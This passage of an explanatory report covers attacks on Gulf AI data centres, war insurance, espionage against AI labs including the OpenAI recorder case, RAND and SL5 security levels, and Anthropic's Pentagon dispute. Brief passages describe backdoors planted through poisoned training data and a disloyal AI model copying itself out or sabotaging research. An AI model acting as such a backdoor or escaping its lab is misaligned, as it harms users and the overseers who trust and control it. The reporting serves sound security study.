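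Spreading data centres across more sites also requires more guards and air defences. Dispersal within one country reduces the damage from a single hit but, like the use of availability zones, doesn't make hits on different sites independent, because an enemy with enough drones can attack several sites in one night.

Officials are considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centres in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Rock and earth give far better protection than a warehouse roof, but digging adds to an already enormous cost and doesn't protect existing data centres. Moving military data into separate sites would also help the UAE meet its duty under the law of war to keep military work away from civilians.

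**Blast-resistant concrete** costs less than a tunnel and suits a building that is still being designed. It would probably help most against near misses and falling debris, which caused the March damage in Bahrain and the damage to the front of Oracle's building in Dubai. Protecting a building from a direct hit by a large missile is much harder.

Backup power and cooling systems let a data centre keep working for a time when the country around it is under attack, but a company can't replace a national power and water system. Liu and Eadicicco note that data centres in the Gulf need water for cooling and that the region gets much of its water from desalination plants, which Iran has also threatened.

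Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and details were under "continuous review". OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither company confirmed the redesign, but the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said on 15 September that the country would change its requirements for data centres. He told Benioff at the Salesforce conference that data centres were "unfortunately" "more important than bridges", according to Stan.

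### Keeping locations quiet

Al Olama also said that the UAE would stop publicising the locations of its data centres. Oracle is also reluctant to disclose where its new sites in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are, Nagraj reports. Withholding locations takes little effort and forces attackers to find the sites themselves. American companies often rent space from local operators in the Gulf, which makes it harder to tell which buildings they use, according to Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026), a Hungarian report on data centre risks.

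Keeping a data centre's location secret probably gains a company time at best against a state. A large data centre is visible from space, and hundreds of builders and suppliers know where it is. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Abu Dhabi campus, whose location was not public, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. Sites that governments and companies have advertised can't be made secret again.

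Secrecy may also conflict with the Mayer Brown lawyers' advice to publicise a site's civilian nature. A company could describe what its data centres do for civilians without saying where they are, but an attacker who doesn't know which building serves hospitals can't easily avoid hitting it.

### Air defences

Governments operate the air defences, so a company's main decision is which government to rely on. Three of Reuters' sources said the UAE's redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment.

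The UAE's air defences have a good record, but their interception rate is hard to calculate. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country, while the UAE says it had shot down 2,845 by 10 May. Some clearly got through, so the two figures can't both be complete counts of the same attacks.

Even if the UAE had stopped 95 percent of 2,800 drones and missiles, 140 would have got through. At 99 percent, 28 would have. Two direct hits were enough to put most of a cloud region out of action. Air defence can keep the great majority of a population from harm, but the owner of one very expensive building needs to know the chance that any drone or missile will reach it.

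Interceptors are expensive and scarce, and in a long war a government may need them for airports, water plants and military bases before it can spare any for data centres. Placing an air-defence battery next to a data centre also has a legal drawback, because the battery is a military objective that the enemy can lawfully attack.

### War-risk insurance and who pays

Insurance determines who pays for the damage when a data centre is attacked. Ordinary property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, so a company needs a separate war-risk policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Many businesses in the Gulf had dropped this cover in recent years because the region seemed safe and they wanted lower premiums.

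Terrorism insurance is not a substitute for war insurance. The Fairmont the Palm, a Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war, was insured against terrorism and sabotage but did not have the additional policy that covers war. Aon, a large insurance broker, offers up to $1 billion of terrorism cover in its programme for data centres, according to Reinsurance News. An owner would have to check whether that covers a drone launched by a state's armed forces.

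War insurance became about 20 times as expensive after the fighting began. Joe Peiser of Aon said in April that a $100 million policy that used to cost $250,000 a year now cost $5 million (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). An analyst at the rating agency S&P put premiums at 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, compared with well under 1 percent in peacetime.

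These prices give a rough idea of how insurers saw the danger. An insurer charging 0.25 percent of the property's value a year breaks even if it has to replace the whole property once in 400 years, and one charging 5 percent breaks even at once in 20 years. The true risk was probably lower, because premiums also include profit and rise when few insurers want the business. Insurers also had little past experience to base prices on. The broker Howden called Iran's strikes the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres, Világgazdaság reports.

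For the largest projects, the limited amount of cover available was a bigger problem than its price. Before the war, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of war cover for one property, but by April the most Aon could arrange was about $100 million. War insurance could have covered a tenth of the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus before the war, but only about 0.3 percent of it in April. In March, the law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) that insurers were also widening their exclusions and cancelling policies at short notice. The market may have recovered somewhat since, although costs were still sharply higher in October.

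Most of the loss from an attack falls on the building's owner, unless a government helps cover it. Amazon can absorb the destruction of a few data centres, but a smaller operator that had borrowed to build one might go bankrupt.

A data centre's customers are in some respects worse placed than its owner. Amazon gave billing relief to customers who relied on the damaged sites, according to The Wall Street Journal, but refunded cloud fees are worth far less than a company's lost records. Cloud contracts commonly excuse the provider for acts of war. A customer's own insurance may not pay either, because the war exclusion applies and the damaged property belongs to someone else. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) found in November that three financial regulators had given three different answers on data centre risk, none of which settled who pays when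 a data centre goes offline.

### Staying in the Gulf or leaving

The Gulf states attract AI companies with cheap energy, plenty of land, quick permits and a great deal of money, which the companies find hard to get at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever, and state-backed investors from the region are among the main backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. The Trump administration has also made it easier for G42 to buy advanced American chips.

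A company that leaves the Gulf may have to wait longer for computing capacity. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that around 20 percent of planned data centre projects could face delays if electricity grid limits are not addressed.

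The case for leaving is that the danger has not passed. The Abu Dhabi campus is within 200 miles of Iran, which has attacked data centres several times. AI data centres are much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier to find and more expensive to lose. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, extended the threats to the industry's backers. He said Iran was creating a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and warned governments, funds and firms to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The war has now lasted nine months. Paul Meeks, an investment analyst, told CNN in March that if it lasted a couple of months, "you have to reassess just about everything."

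Companies have mostly stayed in the Gulf so far. Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects there was generally continuing in late October, EnterpriseAM reported. Some projects were late, but largely because of worldwide shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The table includes plans as well as finished work.

| Company | Position in September and October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Khazna (UAE) | Still planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus by the end of the year |
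| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Raising an initial $2.5 billion, with plans for more than 6 gigawatts |
| Microsoft | New Saudi cloud region due to open in November |
| Amazon | Up to 50 megawatts in a new Saudi AI zone by 2028, Bahrain's future undecided |
| Oracle | Opening more data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| OpenAI | No signed lease for the Abu Dhabi campus |

This is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears. Khazna and Humain have state backing and national plans to fulfil, so they would probably build even if private investors thought the risk too high. Microsoft and Oracle had commitments to customers in the region. Jacopo Picelli of FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data centre operators there, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but some foreign ones preferred to wait and see. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University who invests in AI, warned that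 without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the giant projects could become "high-tech real estate without servers".

Other countries hope to benefit. In the summer, two Egyptian firms, Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and A15, committed an initial $400 million to data centres. The sum is small next to the Gulf's plans. Egypt carries risks too, but it is much farther from Iran than the Gulf is.

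Different kinds of work can call for different locations. A bank in Dubai that has to keep its records in the UAE needs a local data centre and should keep a copy abroad if the law permits. An AI lab that answers questions for users in the region can put some machines there and send the traffic elsewhere if it loses them. It has much less reason to put a large part of its training capacity in range of Iranian missiles, especially if it could not insure the chips. If it rents capacity in the Gulf from a state-backed owner, the owner bears most of the physical risk, but the lab could still lose the computing power it was counting on.

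### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, President Trump gave American companies another reason to hesitate before building data centres abroad. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he told reporters, then said they could but would have to pay "a tremendous tax". He said he had not yet told his staff about the idea, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

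The tax is unlikely to take effect soon. Only Congress can create a federal tax, and Trump named no existing law that would let him impose one (IBTimes UK, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*, 2026). His party lost both houses of Congress in November's elections. The idea also contradicts his policy in 2025, when he travelled to Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt campus.

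New limits on chip exports may matter more in practice. In November the Commerce Department introduced restrictions meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get round chip controls, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. The newspaper suggests that American pressure could speed up the growth of the Gulf's own AI industry. The effect of a tax would depend largely on how Congress wrote it. If it applied only to companies that build data centres abroad, Amazon would pay tax on its own sites in Saudi Arabia, but an American lab renting computers from G42 might pay nothing.

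## Guarding models and offices against spies

A spy can copy a model without damaging the data centre that runs it, so concrete and air defences do not prevent the theft. In 2023 the intelligence chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made a rare joint public appearance at Stanford University. They warned technology companies that authoritarian governments were intent on stealing their innovations, according to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, an Albanian article on espionage against the industry.

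The article suggests that the companies may still be badly prepared for old-fashioned spying. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research organisations with no plans for a product, and researchers are used to sharing what they find. By November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion.

### What a state might want

A model's weights are the most valuable single thing to steal, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out. But a thief would need many chips to run the copy on a large scale, and the copy would fall behind once the lab trained a better model.

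A lab's methods may stay useful for longer than its models, because a rival can train its own models with them, and they are also easier to steal. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government.

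A state that only wants to use a model may not need to steal its weights, and securing them does not prevent such use. Anthropic says it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and that the group succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Securing the weights also does not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this.

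Spies may be more interested in an AI lab's users than in its technology. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing private account information to Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics. People tell chatbots far more than they put in a Twitter account, so an AI lab's records would be at least as useful to a government hunting dissidents.

A state could also try to change a model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A backdoor is a simple form of subversion in which the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. It might write secure software for most customers but leave a security hole whenever the code appears to belong to an American government contractor. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests,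 but a backdoor can stay hidden if the testers don't know the trigger.

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without entering the lab. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and Banerjee and Aarne think the main danger is that someone will plant harmful text in the training data. They cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of several sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading labs' models, so the exact number may not carry over. But it is troubling that the larger models did not need more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, even though they trained on more data.

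### How spies get in

Spies usually recruit employees gradually. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI officer, says recruitment can begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The early signs he lists are repeated questions about sensitive work, insistence on meeting influential colleagues and requests for secrecy. Any of these can be innocent, so staff need someone they can tell without getting a friend into trouble.

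In the Twitter case, Ahmad Abouammo began working for the Saudis in 2014, a week after he met a foreign official in London, according to Scripps News' *DOJ charges former Twitter employees of spying*. The complaint says he received $100,000 and a watch worth about $20,000. A jury convicted him in 2022. He was an American citizen, so a company that watched only its foreign staff would have missed him.

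A job offer, like a bribe, can induce an employee to steal secrets. Android Central's *Ex-Google employee charged with stealing AI tech, working with Chinese companies* reports that, according to prosecutors, Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, and a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer. The files were about the software and computers Google uses to train AI. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

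Personal relationships are harder for a company to police. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, citing guidance from the American government that his return posed no risk to national security, Albeu reported.

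Coercion can work on people who would never take a bribe. An employee with parents in an authoritarian country may have to choose between protecting them and protecting the company. This risk depends more on where an employee's family lives than on the employee's citizenship.

Some spies try to get hired by the companies they target. In its October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned of state-sponsored hackers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic did not say how many false applicants it had found or who had sent them. The man who allegedly posted threats against employees' children in April also applied under a false name, but he has no known link to a state.

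North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and they send their pay to the regime. Officials estimate that this has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*. Accomplices in the United States keep the employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers appear to be logging in from there. One such "laptop farm" produced more than $17 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* (2026). The workers mostly want the salary, but they could also use their logins to copy files.

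Hackers may find it easier to attack a lab's suppliers than the lab itself. Microsoft's president told Congress in 2024 that Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. Labs also depend on cloud companies, chip makers, equipment suppliers and security contractors, whose employees they did not choose. Spies can also gather information without entering a lab's offices. The Russian accused of following Palantir's staff allegedly photographed their screens in cafés.

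### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a San Francisco meeting room where executives discussed research, product plans and commercial partnerships. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report on the criminal complaint.

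OpenAI used its own AI models to help work out what the device was and where it had come from. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television.

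On 5 October he allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the office containing his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder. Investigators also say they found prompts about how to "build a continuous audio recorder" on a chatbot account linked to his wife, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

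Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

In October the government suggested that Saudi Arabia might be involved. Prosecutors said that Alfozan had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia and told him that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", a common way to agree, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors also said he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which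 relays a *Fortune* report.

Judge Alex Tse refused bail to an OpenAI staffer accused of planting a recording device in an office, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay the staffer's entire bond, however large, an offer Tse said "reads like it's a complete blank check."

Much of this has a possible innocent explanation. Saudi Arabia is spending billions on AI and would naturally try to recruit a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and consulates do help citizens in trouble. The engineer's family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, but his lawyers said his wife's right to stay ended that day. They also said the electronics in his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box. Even in October, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a government or improve his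 own business prospects.

By late November, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of the employee's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineering lead may have such material for his work, so finding it does not prove theft. On the public evidence, this is alleged eavesdropping by an employee, with no proven link to a state.

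The case still shows how little equipment a spy would need. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", but Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, described it as a $14 Chinese-made circuit board. Vetting might not have helped. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2025, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. A locked door would have been more useful than vetting. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

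### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists often rate a lab's defences on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker the lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
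| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

Level 5 is less certain than the others, because RAND wrote only that such a system could "plausibly" stop these operations. The levels also don't measure how likely an attack is. A lab at level 3 may go for years without losing anything if no capable state makes that lab a priority.

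### What level 5 would require

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of rules for reaching the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. These experts are years ahead of publicly known techniques and can use access their government has built up over decades, such as existing spies and compromised equipment.

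They are mainly concerned with a lab whose models are close to doing AI research without people. Such a lab might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it, which makes strict isolation more practical. Other governments would also want to steal from or sabotage that lab more than any other.

The draft's rules for buildings borrow from the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle its most secret intelligence. Entrances have two sets of doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Shielding stops equipment from leaking radio signals that someone outside could read. Anything connected to the protected network must be inside a "Red Zone". Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter it without an escort, and they may not work there alone.

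The protected network has no connection to the internet. The most important models run in smaller "Weight Enclaves" within it, each in a single building. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they can run there. The draft also sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so an attacker who gets past everything else still can't take the weights out quickly.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second. If the enclave's outgoing link were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying the model would take 231 days, even if the thief used the link's full capacity. The lab would have that long to notice the theft, and by then it might have a better model.

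The limit also restricts the lab. At roughly six bytes per English word, 100 kilobytes per second is about 17,000 words per second. That is plenty for human readers, but 340 AI agents that each wrote 50 words a second would use it up. A lab with thousands of agents would need a higher limit, which would help the thief as well. (These numbers are invented, and the right limit would depend on the model and how the lab used it.)

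The draft would make it even harder to train one model across several sites, which already requires very fast links, because larger transfers would have to be carried by hand on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make such training infeasible and ask for ideas. It would particularly complicate the UAE's plan to spread its AI campus over several sites.

Checks on staff become stricter as their access increases, from basic checks to interviews with employees and the people who know them. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models. It is very unlikely that both are spies if the company pairs employees at random, but the risk is higher if employees can choose their partners. The draft also allows for restrictions on former employees, since they still remember the methods.

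**Chips and suppliers.** Chips should decrypt the weights only inside the processor, so that the rest of the computer and anyone tapping its wiring can't read them. Current commercial chips don't meet this standard, and new security features take years to design. Labs would also have to inspect equipment for tampering and screen outside training data for hidden attacks, though nobody yet knows how to screen data reliably against a skilled attacker.

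The draft also counts a disloyal AI model as an insider threat, because it might try to copy itself out or sabotage research. Many of the same barriers would hold it back, but the draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

### How far the labs are from it

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, Newsit reported in December. If so, they can resist ordinary criminals but not a capable state that makes a serious effort. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state threats and called the protection of its strongest models a national security issue. OpenAI said security was a priority and it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

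The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch on the full set of controls within six months of deciding to. It therefore started with buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The timing is tight, since OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to it.

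Labs probably can't reach level 5 alone. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere what mattered most. The top answer was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the top answer, because deterrence isn't something a company can sell.

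Vetting is another reason to involve the government, which can look into an applicant's foreign contacts in ways an employer can't. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

Encryption is a newer problem. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor general, Newsit reported. Spies may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A lab's weights might be worth little after two years, but its methods and its customers' conversations could still be valuable. The SL5 draft relies on encryption to connect separate sites, and it had already left open whether those links can withstand an attack by a state.

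### What the labs have changed

OpenAI had tightened its security well before anyone found the recorder. It added biometric checks at its offices, isolated sensitive information and vetted staff more strictly, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI began this work in 2024 and sped it up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. It also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and gives them different access rules, Constantin reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

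Several companies have hired people who used to catch spies, or were spies. The table combines Constantin's account with OODA Loop's.

| Company | Offices and information | People |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biometric checks, turnstiles, "tented spaces", isolated information | An FBI veteran, Aristedes Mahairas, as head of corporate security since August 2025, recruits from the CIA, and a former head of the National Security Agency on the board |
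| Anthropic | Access controls and monitoring for insider risks | Intelligence veterans in "internal risk" roles, and an advisory council that includes a former deputy director of the CIA |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit | No comparable hires reported |

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in the first ten and a half months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, according to figures from the data company Revelio Labs reported by Amar Ujala. The company was also growing fast, so security may not have taken up a larger share of its staff. Salaries for such jobs in the industry run from $200,000 to $500,000, and experienced people are scarce.

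These measures deal mainly with people and offices. They would make it harder to plant a recorder or wander into the wrong meeting, but they reveal little about whether a hacker could reach the weights. Former intelligence officers know how states recruit and run agents, which most software engineers don't. They are also used to organisations where secrecy is normal, but that secrecy may be harder to introduce at a company that depends on researchers talking to each other.

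### What strict security costs

Security measures slow research. A researcher who has to wait for a colleague's approval, a signed program or a drive from another building will run fewer experiments. Compartments also keep teams from seeing each other's useful work, so two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it. Newsit noted that the specialists' proposals could delay new models while the labs are racing each other. A lab that tightened its rules alone would be delayed while its competitors kept going.

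Foreign-born staff are likely to face more suspicion than their colleagues. American and Californian law forbids OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality, and doing so would also deprive it of many good researchers. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that "we need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," but admitted that this carried risks.

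Even a good screening method would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose four of a lab's 4,000 employees are spies, and the lab uses a check that catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 200 innocent employees and three or four spies, so more than 98 percent of those flagged would be innocent. If the check gives weight to trips abroad or relatives overseas, most of the 200 will be immigrants. Some will leave, and others may stop reporting suspicious approaches for fear of becoming suspects.

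The Alfozan case could make this worse. Officials spoke of national security for weeks before prosecutors said they had no evidence of espionage. Colleagues from the same country, or from any country with an active intelligence service, may reasonably wonder whether their own messages home would look suspicious in a court filing.

Strict secrecy can also silence critics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the 2023 hack that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the stated reason was a leak of other information but the real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

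Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but it shows a problem with rules against leaking. Monitoring for unhappy employees who copy documents will find spies, but also people collecting evidence that a model is dangerous. Restricting information to small groups also means fewer people know enough to object. A lab could partly make up for this by giving employees a protected way to reach the board or an outside regulator, separate from the team that investigates leaks.

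### The argument for accepting the cost

Supporters of strict controls reply that a lab without them will eventually lose its weights, because a state that can spend $1 billion on one operation will get past defences designed to stop criminals. The lab would then have paid for a model that its rivals could run without safeguards, and the months it saved by moving quickly would have helped those rivals too.

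Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict controls slow its work by 10 percent for a year, shortening its lead by 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out all six months, the controls are worthwhile when they cut the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6), for example from 50 percent to below 30. If the chance was only 10 percent to begin with, the controls can't save as much of the lead, on average, as they lose.

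Much therefore depends on how likely theft is, which is hard to judge from the public record. In the cases above, people allegedly took user data, documents and conversations, but nobody is known to have taken a lab's weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful theft might go unnoticed, and OpenAI did not make the much less serious hack of 2023 public for more than a year. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a state could do with a model that has no safeguards. Including it would strengthen the case for stricter controls, possibly by a lot.

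A lab can avoid some of the drawbacks of tighter security by choosing its controls carefully. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring two people for any operation on the weights or limiting how fast data can leave, work against an American recruited as a spy as well as a foreigner planted as one, and the company doesn't have to guess who is disloyal. A lab can reserve the most burdensome rules for the few people who handle the weights directly and let everyone else work much as before.

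That would still leave the methods exposed. Hundreds of researchers know them, and a lab can't limit how fast that knowledge spreads when those researchers change jobs, go to conferences or talk over lunch.

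## Deciding whether to work for governments under threat

A company can try to give a hostile state less reason to attack it by refusing government work or restricting how governments use its products, but its own government may then punish it. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

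### Four choices

| Choice | Exposure to foreign attack | Pressure from the company's own government |
|---|---|---|
| Decline state work | Takes away the usual accusation, but a famous or valuable company may still be a target | The government can buy elsewhere or try to compel the company to supply it |
| Accept with limits on use | Close to full acceptance, unless the limits rule out the work the enemy objects to | High if the government later wants the limits removed |
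| Accept in a separate unit with its own staff and servers | Lower for civilian customers, higher for the unit | Depends on the terms, because separation does not settle a dispute over limits |
| Accept fully | High, and hard to deny | Lowest at first, though the company may come to depend on the work |

Refusing military work takes effect slowly when a lab already has military users. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, so American forces were still using it when they began bombing Iran the next day. A lab that has never worked for a state has less to undo, but it would still have to stop cloud providers and contractors from passing its models to the military.

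A limit on how a military uses a lab's model reduces the threat from that military's enemies only if it rules out something they object to. Anthropic's limits covered mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Neither limit stopped officers from using Claude to help select targets in Iran. A ban on all targeting work might reduce the threat more, but Iran would have to believe the ban was being followed, and the lab may be unable to check that. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

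A lab can set up a separate unit for government work whether it limits that work or accepts all of it. Anthropic has partly done this by building special models, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used through partners' platforms since March 2025. Separate servers mainly protect civilian customers, because an enemy then has less reason to bomb the buildings they rely on. They offer much less protection to staff outside the unit, who still work for the same company. A small lab may struggle to find enough people with security clearances.

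Accepting all of a government's terms avoids a fight over them, but the government may still distrust the lab. In the California case, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgments into a model regardless of the contract. The judge took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by signing. Governments could suspect any lab of the same thing, since nobody can yet fully inspect what a model has learned.

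### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so other labs faced the demand too.

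Anthropic's chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called today's models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that Anthropic had also taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms.

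Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

The Pentagon has a better reply to the second objection than to the first. A manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it can't do safely. But if Congress has left a practice legal, a supplier that forbids it replaces the elected government's judgment with its own, at least for its own product. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

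The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had asked for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He described this as an approval role in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage limits.

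### The "supply chain risk" designation

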